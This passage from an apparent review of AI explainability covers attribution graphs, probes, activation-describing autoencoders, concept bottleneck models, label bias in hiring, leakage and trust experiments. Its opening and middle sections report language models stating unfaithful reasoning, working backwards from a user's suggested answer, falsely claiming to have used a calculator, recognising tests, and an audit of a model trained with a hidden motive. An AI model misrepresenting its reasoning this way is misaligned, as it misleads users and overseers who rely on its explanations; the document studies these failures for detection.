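In another case, the model was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It cannot calculate such a cosine directly. The prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote steps that led to those instead. The true cosine is about 0.76, so a reader would have seen a slightly inaccurate calculation and no sign that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

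When the user did not suggest an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The graph showed no trace of a real calculation, but the graph was partial, so one may still have taken place.

Other explanations passed the check. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. In a medical example, the patient was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model proposed asking about visual disturbances. It explained that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used that word, but pre-eclampsia features were active in the network and did drive the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead proposed asking about appetite, which fits a bile disorder that it had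 also represented.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them, and they had a clear idea of what they might find. An auditor investigating a refused loan, with no suspicion about why it was refused, would have a harder job.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A chain of thought can also misrepresent *when* a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations. They applied the probes at each point in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and had a different language model, the monitor, read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

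On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The table gives the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means they improved at nearly the same rate.

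| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap differed sharply between easy and hard questions for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. Probes detected the answer later in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, presumably because those models had to work out what the largest one could recall.

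In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version. Its written reasoning then identified the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

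Such changes of direction seem to carry some information. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. Those responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues could not establish that the written changes coincided with the internal ones. The text changed after the probe's reading in some settings and before it in others, and the pattern depended on how they defined a change.

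A model that reaches its answer early can still state its reasons accurately. A lender's model might reach a refusal because of a short credit history as soon as it has read the form, and then write a page that correctly cites that history. But the page would misleadingly suggest that the decision was open until the end. Models can also reach their answers early on hard questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 80% halved the length of its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy.

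### Comparing stated reasons with decoded activity

Probes of this kind show which answer a model is about to give, but not why. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's stated reasons with its internal ones. It uses questions with one unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, which is Sweden, the model must first identify the director as Ingmar Bergman.

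The researchers asked a model a question, asked it to justify its answer, and noted the person named in the justification. To check whether the network had represented the same person, they took its activations at the film's title from seven layers, inserted each into a new prompt in place of a word, and had the model describe the inserted activation. They counted the explanation as faithful if the person it named appeared in any of the seven descriptions.

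By this measure, only 22.8% of explanations from the smaller of two Gemma 2 models were faithful, and 23.6% from the larger. When the final answer was right, around 40% of explanations named the correct person even though the descriptions did not refer to that person. Bhan and colleagues call this behaviour "explainer parrot". The model may have reached "Sweden" by some shortcut and added Bergman afterwards.

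These rates probably understate faithfulness. The descriptions contained the correct intermediate step for only about a fifth of all questions, so a true explanation would often have failed the check because the method missed the evidence. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have looked at too small a part of the network. The breakdown by type of explanation is also unreliable, because the larger model's shares add up to 104% even though the categories do not overlap.

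Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, extend the comparison to long reasoning. Tracing every word would take too much computation, so they trace a few words in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. They turn the results into a network of linked sentences. They then build a second network from the model's activations, averaged over each written sentence, and use the distance between the two networks as a score for unfaithfulness. The score beat earlier detectors on four sets of labelled examples. But it is a single number, so it can flag a chain of thought as suspect without identifying the false reason. The labels also came from outward signs of unfaithfulness, so agreeing with them is weaker evidence than finding a known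 internal cause.

### Whether models have access to their own states

If models could observe their own activations, their self-explanations would deserve more trust. There is some evidence that they can. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jack Lindsey that models can sometimes report the content of a pattern that researchers have added to their activations. This is a strong test because the researchers know what they added and the pattern appears nowhere in the prompt.

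Haiku also has a mechanism that tracks whether a name is familiar. Its "can't answer" features are active by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them, while an invented name such as Michael Batkin leaves them active. Lindsey and colleagues describe circuits like this as primitive signs of "metacognition", or knowledge about one's own knowledge.

Both kinds of access fall well short of what an explanation needs. A model that can sometimes name an added pattern may be unable to identify which of its ordinary activations caused a decision, and recognising a name is different from identifying how it reached a conclusion about that name. In the addition case, Haiku gave the right sum but did not describe its method accurately. This is consistent with the simulatability tests, where models' own explanations had a small advantage over explanations from other models.

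### Training a copy to describe activations

Instead of relying on the model's own reports, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a model to translate its activations. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which they measure as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

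Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

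Descriptions of a model's internal workings can also reveal things that don't appear in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check directly whether the model "believed" it was being tested, but the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real inside the model.

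However, the descriptions contain invented details. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and a false detail on the right theme may do that well enough. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more often true, and they look for themes instead of relying on single statements.

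In one test, automated auditors investigated a model that had been trained to have a hidden motive. Using descriptions of the model's activations, but without access to its training data, they identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% using other tools. That is a clear improvement, but failing to find a hidden motive is still weak evidence that there isn't one. The method is also limited by the computation it needs, since describing each activation takes hundreds of words.

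### How faithful the internal explanations are

An attribution graph is an explanation of a network, so it can be unfaithful too. The substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. They left out the prompts on which the original was most confident, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. To study one prompt, they added correction terms that made the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly, but these terms have no interpretation. In a graph that they present as representative, features supplied about 80% of the important inputs, and about 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt through features.

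Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the substitute also works the same way as the original by making the same change to both. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A change that alters the final answer as predicted, as in the Sacramento case, is therefore better evidence than the graph alone.

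Different substitutes can also give different accounts of the same step. For a prompt about Copenhagen, one substitute produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, while another merged the chain into its first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but if the original network uses a chain, the simpler graph misdescribes it. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring networks' internal workings. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* confirmed that the method can find real structure, but reported hints that different substitutes divide a mechanism differently. Gauderis and colleagues argue more generally that current methods only approximate faithfulness. If researchers split a network into the wrong parts, they could describe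 each part correctly and still fail to explain the whole.

Coverage is also limited. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The 0.6 to 0.8 reported in 2026 measures how much of an activation a description preserves, so it does not update that estimate of how often researchers understand a decision.

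Many of the failures involve attention, which the original graphs take as given. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct answer led to "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph for a language model that reads an application and chooses between "approve" and "refuse" could easily be just as uninformative. Later work has begun to trace attention too, but many questions about it remain open.

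Finally, someone has to decide what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during", using twelve prompts that Haiku completed with that word. No single feature was active on all twelve, so a general label such as "say 'during'" covers a group of features that the researchers assembled themselves. *ADAG* (2026) automates this work by grouping features according to their roles in the computation and using software to label them. This saves labour, but an automatic label can be as wrong as a human one. A lender's auditor who sees a group of features labelled "unstable finances" would still have to test whether the group responds to unstable finances or to recent immigration.

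## Explanations in human concepts and the biases they can carry

Concept-based explanations usually start with an idea that people choose, such as "striped" or "bone spur". People collect examples of the idea, then either look for it in a trained network or train a new network to use it. The order is reversed when researchers find a group of features in a network and then label it "unstable finances". Concept-based explanations use words their readers already know, but the people who choose the words and examples can introduce their own prejudices through both.

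### Looking for a concept in a finished network

TCAV, which did better than heat maps at revealing the hospital tags planted in X-ray models, looks for a concept in a network that already exists. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe how it works. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst would:

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
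2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. Calculate, for each zebra photo, whether the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction *v*.
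5. Report the share of zebra photos for which it would.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for photo *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation, and the dot means multiplying this list by *v* entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the layer has two units and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the rates for one photo are 0.5 and −0.2, then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, which is positive, so the photo counts towards the TCAV score for stripes. If the rates for another photo are 0.1 and −0.4, then S = −0.26, and that photo doesn't count. If 80 of 100 zebra photos count, the TCAV score is 0.8.

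A photo counts the same whether its zebra score would rise a lot or hardly at all, so a TCAV score of 0.8 measures how consistent the effect is, not how large. Even a set of photos with nothing in common produces some direction. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and discarding a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

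TCAV was tested on networks trained with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Running the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw saliency maps instead could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

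### Making a network decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses the concepts by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. One network, *g*, looks at the X-ray and scores ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another, *f*, sees only those ten scores and predicts the grade:

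ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training example needs both the right answer and a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores. In joint training, both learn together, so training can adjust *g*'s concept scores to make the final answer more accurate. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

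| Training | Error in arthritis grade (on a scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and it also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can change that score, and *f* recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels, fixing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

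Because *f* receives only the named scores, this design guarantees that those scores produced the decision. It does not fully solve the problem of faithfulness, because nothing ensures that the score called "bone spur" measures only bone spurs.

### How a hairstyle becomes a reason

Suppose a company trains a concept bottleneck model on recorded job interviews. The model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on three concepts and combines them:

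0.5 × relevant experience + 0.3 × clear communication + 0.2 × professional appearance

Candidates need a score of at least 0.70 to go through. To train the model, the company paid annotators to label thousands of earlier interviews, and the annotators often marked candidates with braids or locs as unprofessional.

A Black woman with braids scores 0.8 for experience, 0.8 for communication and 0.2 for appearance. Her total is 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the company rejects her. The letter says that she fell short on professional appearance. With a different hairstyle, she might have scored 0.9 for appearance, which would have raised her total to 0.82.

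That explanation is faithful, because the appearance score did lower her total and a score of 0.3 would have got her through. It is also plausible, because employers commonly care about appearance. A heat map that highlighted her braids would have alarmed almost anyone who saw it, but a low appearance score sounds like the result of company policy, even though it uses her hairstyle as a proxy for ethnicity.

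The usual checks would not catch this. Developers measure concept accuracy by comparing the model's scores with the annotators' labels, so a model that reproduces the annotators' prejudice exactly is rated fully accurate. The letter leads the candidate to dispute whether she looked professional, when the problem is what the annotators counted as professional. A recruiter who shares the annotators' view of hair will see nothing to correct when reviewing the case.

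### Choosing what to look for

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that people may fail to choose the right concepts for TCAV to test. They do not measure how often this happens, but their results include an example. For a widely used object-recognition network, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst who tested only "ball" and "hoop" might have got high scores for both and never learned about the jerseys.

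The same applies to a concept bottleneck, where the list of concepts determines in advance which reasons can appear in the model's explanations. "Professional appearance" harmed the candidate partly because someone chose to include it in the list. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that the choice of concepts carries cultural and social assumptions that may disadvantage some groups.

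Ghorbani and colleagues address this by letting software find the concepts. Their method, ACE, cuts about 50 pictures of one class into patches of three sizes and runs the patches through the network. It groups patches that produce similar activations, drops the outliers, and calculates a TCAV score for each group. In their tests, the groups made sense to people. When 30 participants were asked to find the odd one out among six patches, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with groups that people had labelled. Removing the five most important groups made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right.

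However, ACE does not name the groups. When participants described each group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Automatic discovery therefore moves some of the human judgement from choosing concepts to naming them. The name matters because a network that responds to people could behave quite differently from one that responds to faces.

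Automatically discovered concepts also appear to be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that bottlenecks built from them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that the concepts miss information in the input. Many methods for discovering concepts also need concepts that can be put into words and another large model that understands the subject, and a specialised task may have neither.

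### Labels that record something else

Even a well-chosen concept depends on its labels. The standard collection of bird photos comes with annotators' judgements on 312 attributes. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tested whether the bird's species or the photo better predicted these judgements. A bird's true colouring should depend largely on its species, but for 112 attributes the photo predicted the judgements better. This could be noise, or something else in the picture may have influenced the annotators. The ten attributes with the largest gap all concerned colour. In one photo of a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird, the light and reflections had led an annotator to mark the back as definitely green.

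These mistakes come from perception, not prejudice, so they show that circumstances can distort concept labels but not how often stereotypes do. The hiring annotators are hypothetical, but real annotators mislabeled even green backs, and a concept such as "professional" leaves much more room for opinion.

Developers can also erase individual differences themselves. Because the bird labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the most common label for the species. If most crows in the collection had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. This is reasonable for crows, but doing the same with people would stereotype them, because each person would get the typical label of their group.

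Bahadori and Heckerman propose a causal correction for distorted labels. They assume that a label *c* has two parts:

c = d + h(u)

Here *d* is the part of the concept that helps to identify the species, and *h(u)* is the effect of hidden circumstances *u*, such as the lighting. If the lighting is unrelated to the species, its effect is the same on average for every species. Averaging the labels within a species therefore removes the differences that lighting causes. The method trains the concept network on these averages instead of the original labels, then trains another network to predict the species from the concepts.

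On artificial data where the true concepts were known, the corrected concepts were closer to them, while the error in the uncorrected concepts did not disappear with more data. On the bird photos, the right species was among the model's top five predictions 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. This gain is weaker evidence that the explanations improved, because the new concept labels are calculated from the species, so they naturally help predict it.

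The correction would probably fail in the hiring case because it depends on the hidden influence being unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the company's former managers disliked braids as much as the annotators did. The annotators' average appearance score might then be 0.8 for candidates the company hired and 0.5 for those it rejected, and the correction would replace every individual label with one of those two numbers. The "professional appearance" label would measure how much a candidate resembles the people the company used to hire. The method can remove an annotator's own errors, but it treats a prejudice that annotators share with past decision-makers as part of the concept.

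### Names that claim more than the examples show

A concept in TCAV is whatever separates one set of pictures from another, and the analyst names it. Kim and colleagues built a direction called "CEO" from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. The direction had evidently captured something about suits, which many executives wear in photos but which don't make someone an executive. If a hiring network scored highly on "CEO", a reader might conclude that it was selecting for leadership when it was actually selecting for suits.

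Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much an explanation depends on the example photos used to produce it. They explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene using two standard collections of labelled photos, ADE20k and Pascal. One simple method predicted the network's answers from the objects in each photo. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual units in the network, and the two collections led to very different labels for 60 of 123 units. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

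Ramaswamy and colleagues also built TCAV directions for 32 concepts from each collection, ADE20k and Pascal. The two directions for a concept had an average similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Each direction usually recognised the concept well within its own collection, so it would have looked sound on its own. The different mix of pictures may explain the low similarity. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but few collections have concept labels.

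Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers for the concepts and found that most were much harder to learn than the scenes. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. Every concept in the explanation of "bathroom" was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on explanations such as "It is a bathroom because there is a toilet and a shower", which suggest that the network recognised those objects first. The network may have recognised the room by other means, and the toilet may appear in the explanation only because bathrooms contain toilets.

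*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises a similar doubt about bottlenecks, because in its attribution maps the concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Attribution maps have serious faults, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Longer explanations could be more accurate, but people struggle to use them. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark the concepts present in a photo and then guess which of four scenes the network had chosen.

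| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example photos, no concepts | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Concepts gave people little or no advantage over example photos, which took less time. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64, but existing methods draw on hundreds or more than a thousand. Someone has to shorten the list, which creates another risk of leaving out the concept that matters.

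### Scores that carry more than the concept

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and a number can carry more information than the yes or no it stands for. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures containing no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both was always no, so the correct answers gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the two scores, still classified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

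The information came from how closely each picture resembled a given digit. A picture of a 9 may score slightly higher for "is a 4" than a picture of a 0 does, so the exact scores contain information about each digit's shape. The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so leakage can occur even when the two networks aren't trained together.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

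leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where *y* is the outcome, *c* is the list of concepts rounded to yes or no, *ĉ* is the list of exact scores, and *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the rounded concepts leave an even chance that a candidate gets the job, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the exact scores always settle the matter with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, and the leakage is 0.53 bits. Two candidates with appearance scores of 0.71 and 0.78 would both count as professional, but the difference between them could still tell the model something about their ethnicity.

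Leakage increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome depended on three unrelated facts, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Predicting the outcome from the true answers for those two gives a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The bottleneck model, trained jointly, reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also contained information about the missing fact. Each predicted that fact at about 0.75. Giving the model a spare unit for the missing fact did not stop this leakage into the named scores. Rounding scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage, but even yes-or-no answers to a modest number of meaningless concepts contained more information about the pictures than expected.

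Ordinary performance figures do not reveal these problems. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. Specialised scores can also mislead. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model, one had almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts. An explanation in terms of those concepts would therefore not show how the model reached its prediction.

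Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck discards information the task needs. On a bird task with only 22 attributes, a strict model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and had about equally accurate concept scores. The two models also largely agreed on which five inputs mattered most for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga kept the leaky model responsive to corrections by training it to do well when a user corrects all its concepts. On this view, when two models give equally partial explanations, the more accurate model is better.

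That argument is a good one for birds, but the additional accuracy of almost 26 percentage points depends on unnamed information. In a hiring model, that information could include ethnicity even if the three named concepts show no sign of it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead limits how much information passes from the input to the concept scores, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy.

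Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to make a prediction worse. Suppose the hiring model underrates the experience of people who changed careers, and an unnamed unit has learned to add a bonus to compensate. A recruiter who corrects the experience score leaves the bonus in place, so the candidate gets credit twice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. The proof shows only that such models exist and doesn't establish how common they are. In experiments, incomplete concept lists were associated with more harm, and training a model for the case where users correct every concept did not reliably protect users who correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues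 reduced this harm substantially by also penalising the model during training whenever one more correction made its predictions worse.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can be faithful on average but much less faithful for one group. Suppose a simple summary of a lender's model matches the model's decisions for 97% of 900 majority applicants and 77% of 100 minority applicants. The overall figure is 95%, but 23% of minority applicants get an explanation that does not fit the decision. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found that explanations were less accurate for some groups than for others.

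Popoola and Sheppard trace such gaps mainly to training data. When a group is small, the model and the explanation method both have few similar cases to use, and simple approximations of the model become less stable. Similarly, if the example images for a medical concept come mostly from one population, the resulting direction in a concept explanation may be less meaningful for patients from another. The disadvantage does not always fall on minorities, since the review also describes a study in which Grad-CAM maps were less precise for pictures of men. The review's summaries call for some caution, because one passage credits a paper with an impossibility proof and another credits the same paper only with specific attacks.

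Popoola and Sheppard also want explanations to be the same for people who differ only in a protected characteristic. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Different explanations would be correct, because the model does treat the two applicants differently. The review describes a method by Wang and Wu that makes feature attributions more alike across groups without retraining the model. If the model still applies different standards, matching explanations would hide the unfairness that the original ones revealed.

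### Using concepts to expose and correct bias

Concepts can also reveal a bias. Kim and colleagues used TCAV on two popular image networks and found that "female" was highly relevant to the answer "apron". They also confirmed an earlier observation that one network associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. Nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. A heat map could not have shown either finding, because it only marks places in a single picture.

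Someone had to suspect these associations before testing for them. In the hiring case, an auditor who thought of hair could collect pictures of braids and test whether the corresponding direction lowers the appearance score. An auditor who tested "professional appearance" instead would find that it raises the chance of a job, as the company intended.

TCAV measures a network but offers no way to change it, so it can reveal a bias but not remove it. Kim and colleagues showed a doctor that a network grading eye disease gave weight to a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe stage, which was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. She said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

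A concept bottleneck can partly protect a model against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%, because species with different backgrounds share attributes such as wing colour. They stress that the benefit depends on the concepts used and on what changes between training and test. A bottleneck that used "professional appearance" as a concept would pass on the bias in that concept.

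The company could delete that concept and retrain. The model would then score the candidate with braids on experience and communication alone, and her letter would no longer mention appearance. But the model would still learn from the company's past decisions, which reflect the old managers' dislike of braids, and Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can encode a missing fact in the remaining scores. Candidates with braids might start to get slightly lower scores for "clear communication". To find out, the company would have to run the same interviews with only the hair altered and compare the scores.

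## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Testing how a hiring model responds to applicants' hair does not show a company how its rejection letters affect the people who read them. To study those effects, researchers give some people a decision or piece of advice with an explanation, give others the same decision or advice without one, and compare the two groups.

### Accepting advice and telling good advice from bad

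Some of these experiments measure only an explanation's reassurance value, while others measure how well people tell right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose a lender's loan officers see a network's recommendations, first without explanations and then with them. The figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept a correct recommendation | 70% | 85% |
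| Officers accept a wrong recommendation | 50% | 70% |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points |

Once the officers have explanations, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and an officer's acceptance is weaker evidence that the recommendation was right. Researchers who surveyed only trust would still judge the explanations a success, because the officers trust the network more.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If a share *p* of the recommendations are correct, and officers accept a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the wrong ones, their share of right decisions is

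p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

When 80% of recommendations are correct, explanations raise the officers' share of correct decisions from 66% to 74%. The officers improve only because they follow a mostly reliable network more often, and they would reach 80% by accepting every recommendation. When half the recommendations are correct, explanations lower the share from 60% to 57.5%. With these numbers, explanations improve decisions if the network is right more than about 57% of the time and worsen them if it is right less often.

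### Explanations without content

Part of the rise in trust may not depend on what an explanation says. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to use it first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

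Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated from the mother's details and how certain it was, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

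| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small to support firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT. One of the empty explanations also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The quoted words give no real reason, but the four people who chose the salad after reading this explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother. The salad figures may therefore reflect the promise more than the presence of a reason.

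Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty explanations, researchers can't tell whether trust rose because of the content or just because participants had something to read.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as zips. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that having to explain one thing exposes the illusion even for unrelated things. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) propose that people have the same illusion about decision-makers. Cadario (2020) studied medical advice and found that the illusion was stronger for a doctor than for an algorithm. Patients may feel that they know how a doctor assesses a mole, though few could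 describe it.

A short description of the algorithm can create a similar feeling about software, and companies have a commercial reason to supply one. Cadario ran online advertisements for a skin-cancer app that appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked more often on the version that briefly explained how the algorithm worked. *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* (Querci, 2022) reports four online experiments in which detailed explanations made people worry less about data collection, partly because they felt they understood the algorithm. Once they worried less, they were also more willing to use the technology. Neither effect depended on the algorithm being accurate or careful with data.

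Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding the algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good grounds. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect depended on what the explanation was about and on whether people thought it would help them use the algorithm better.

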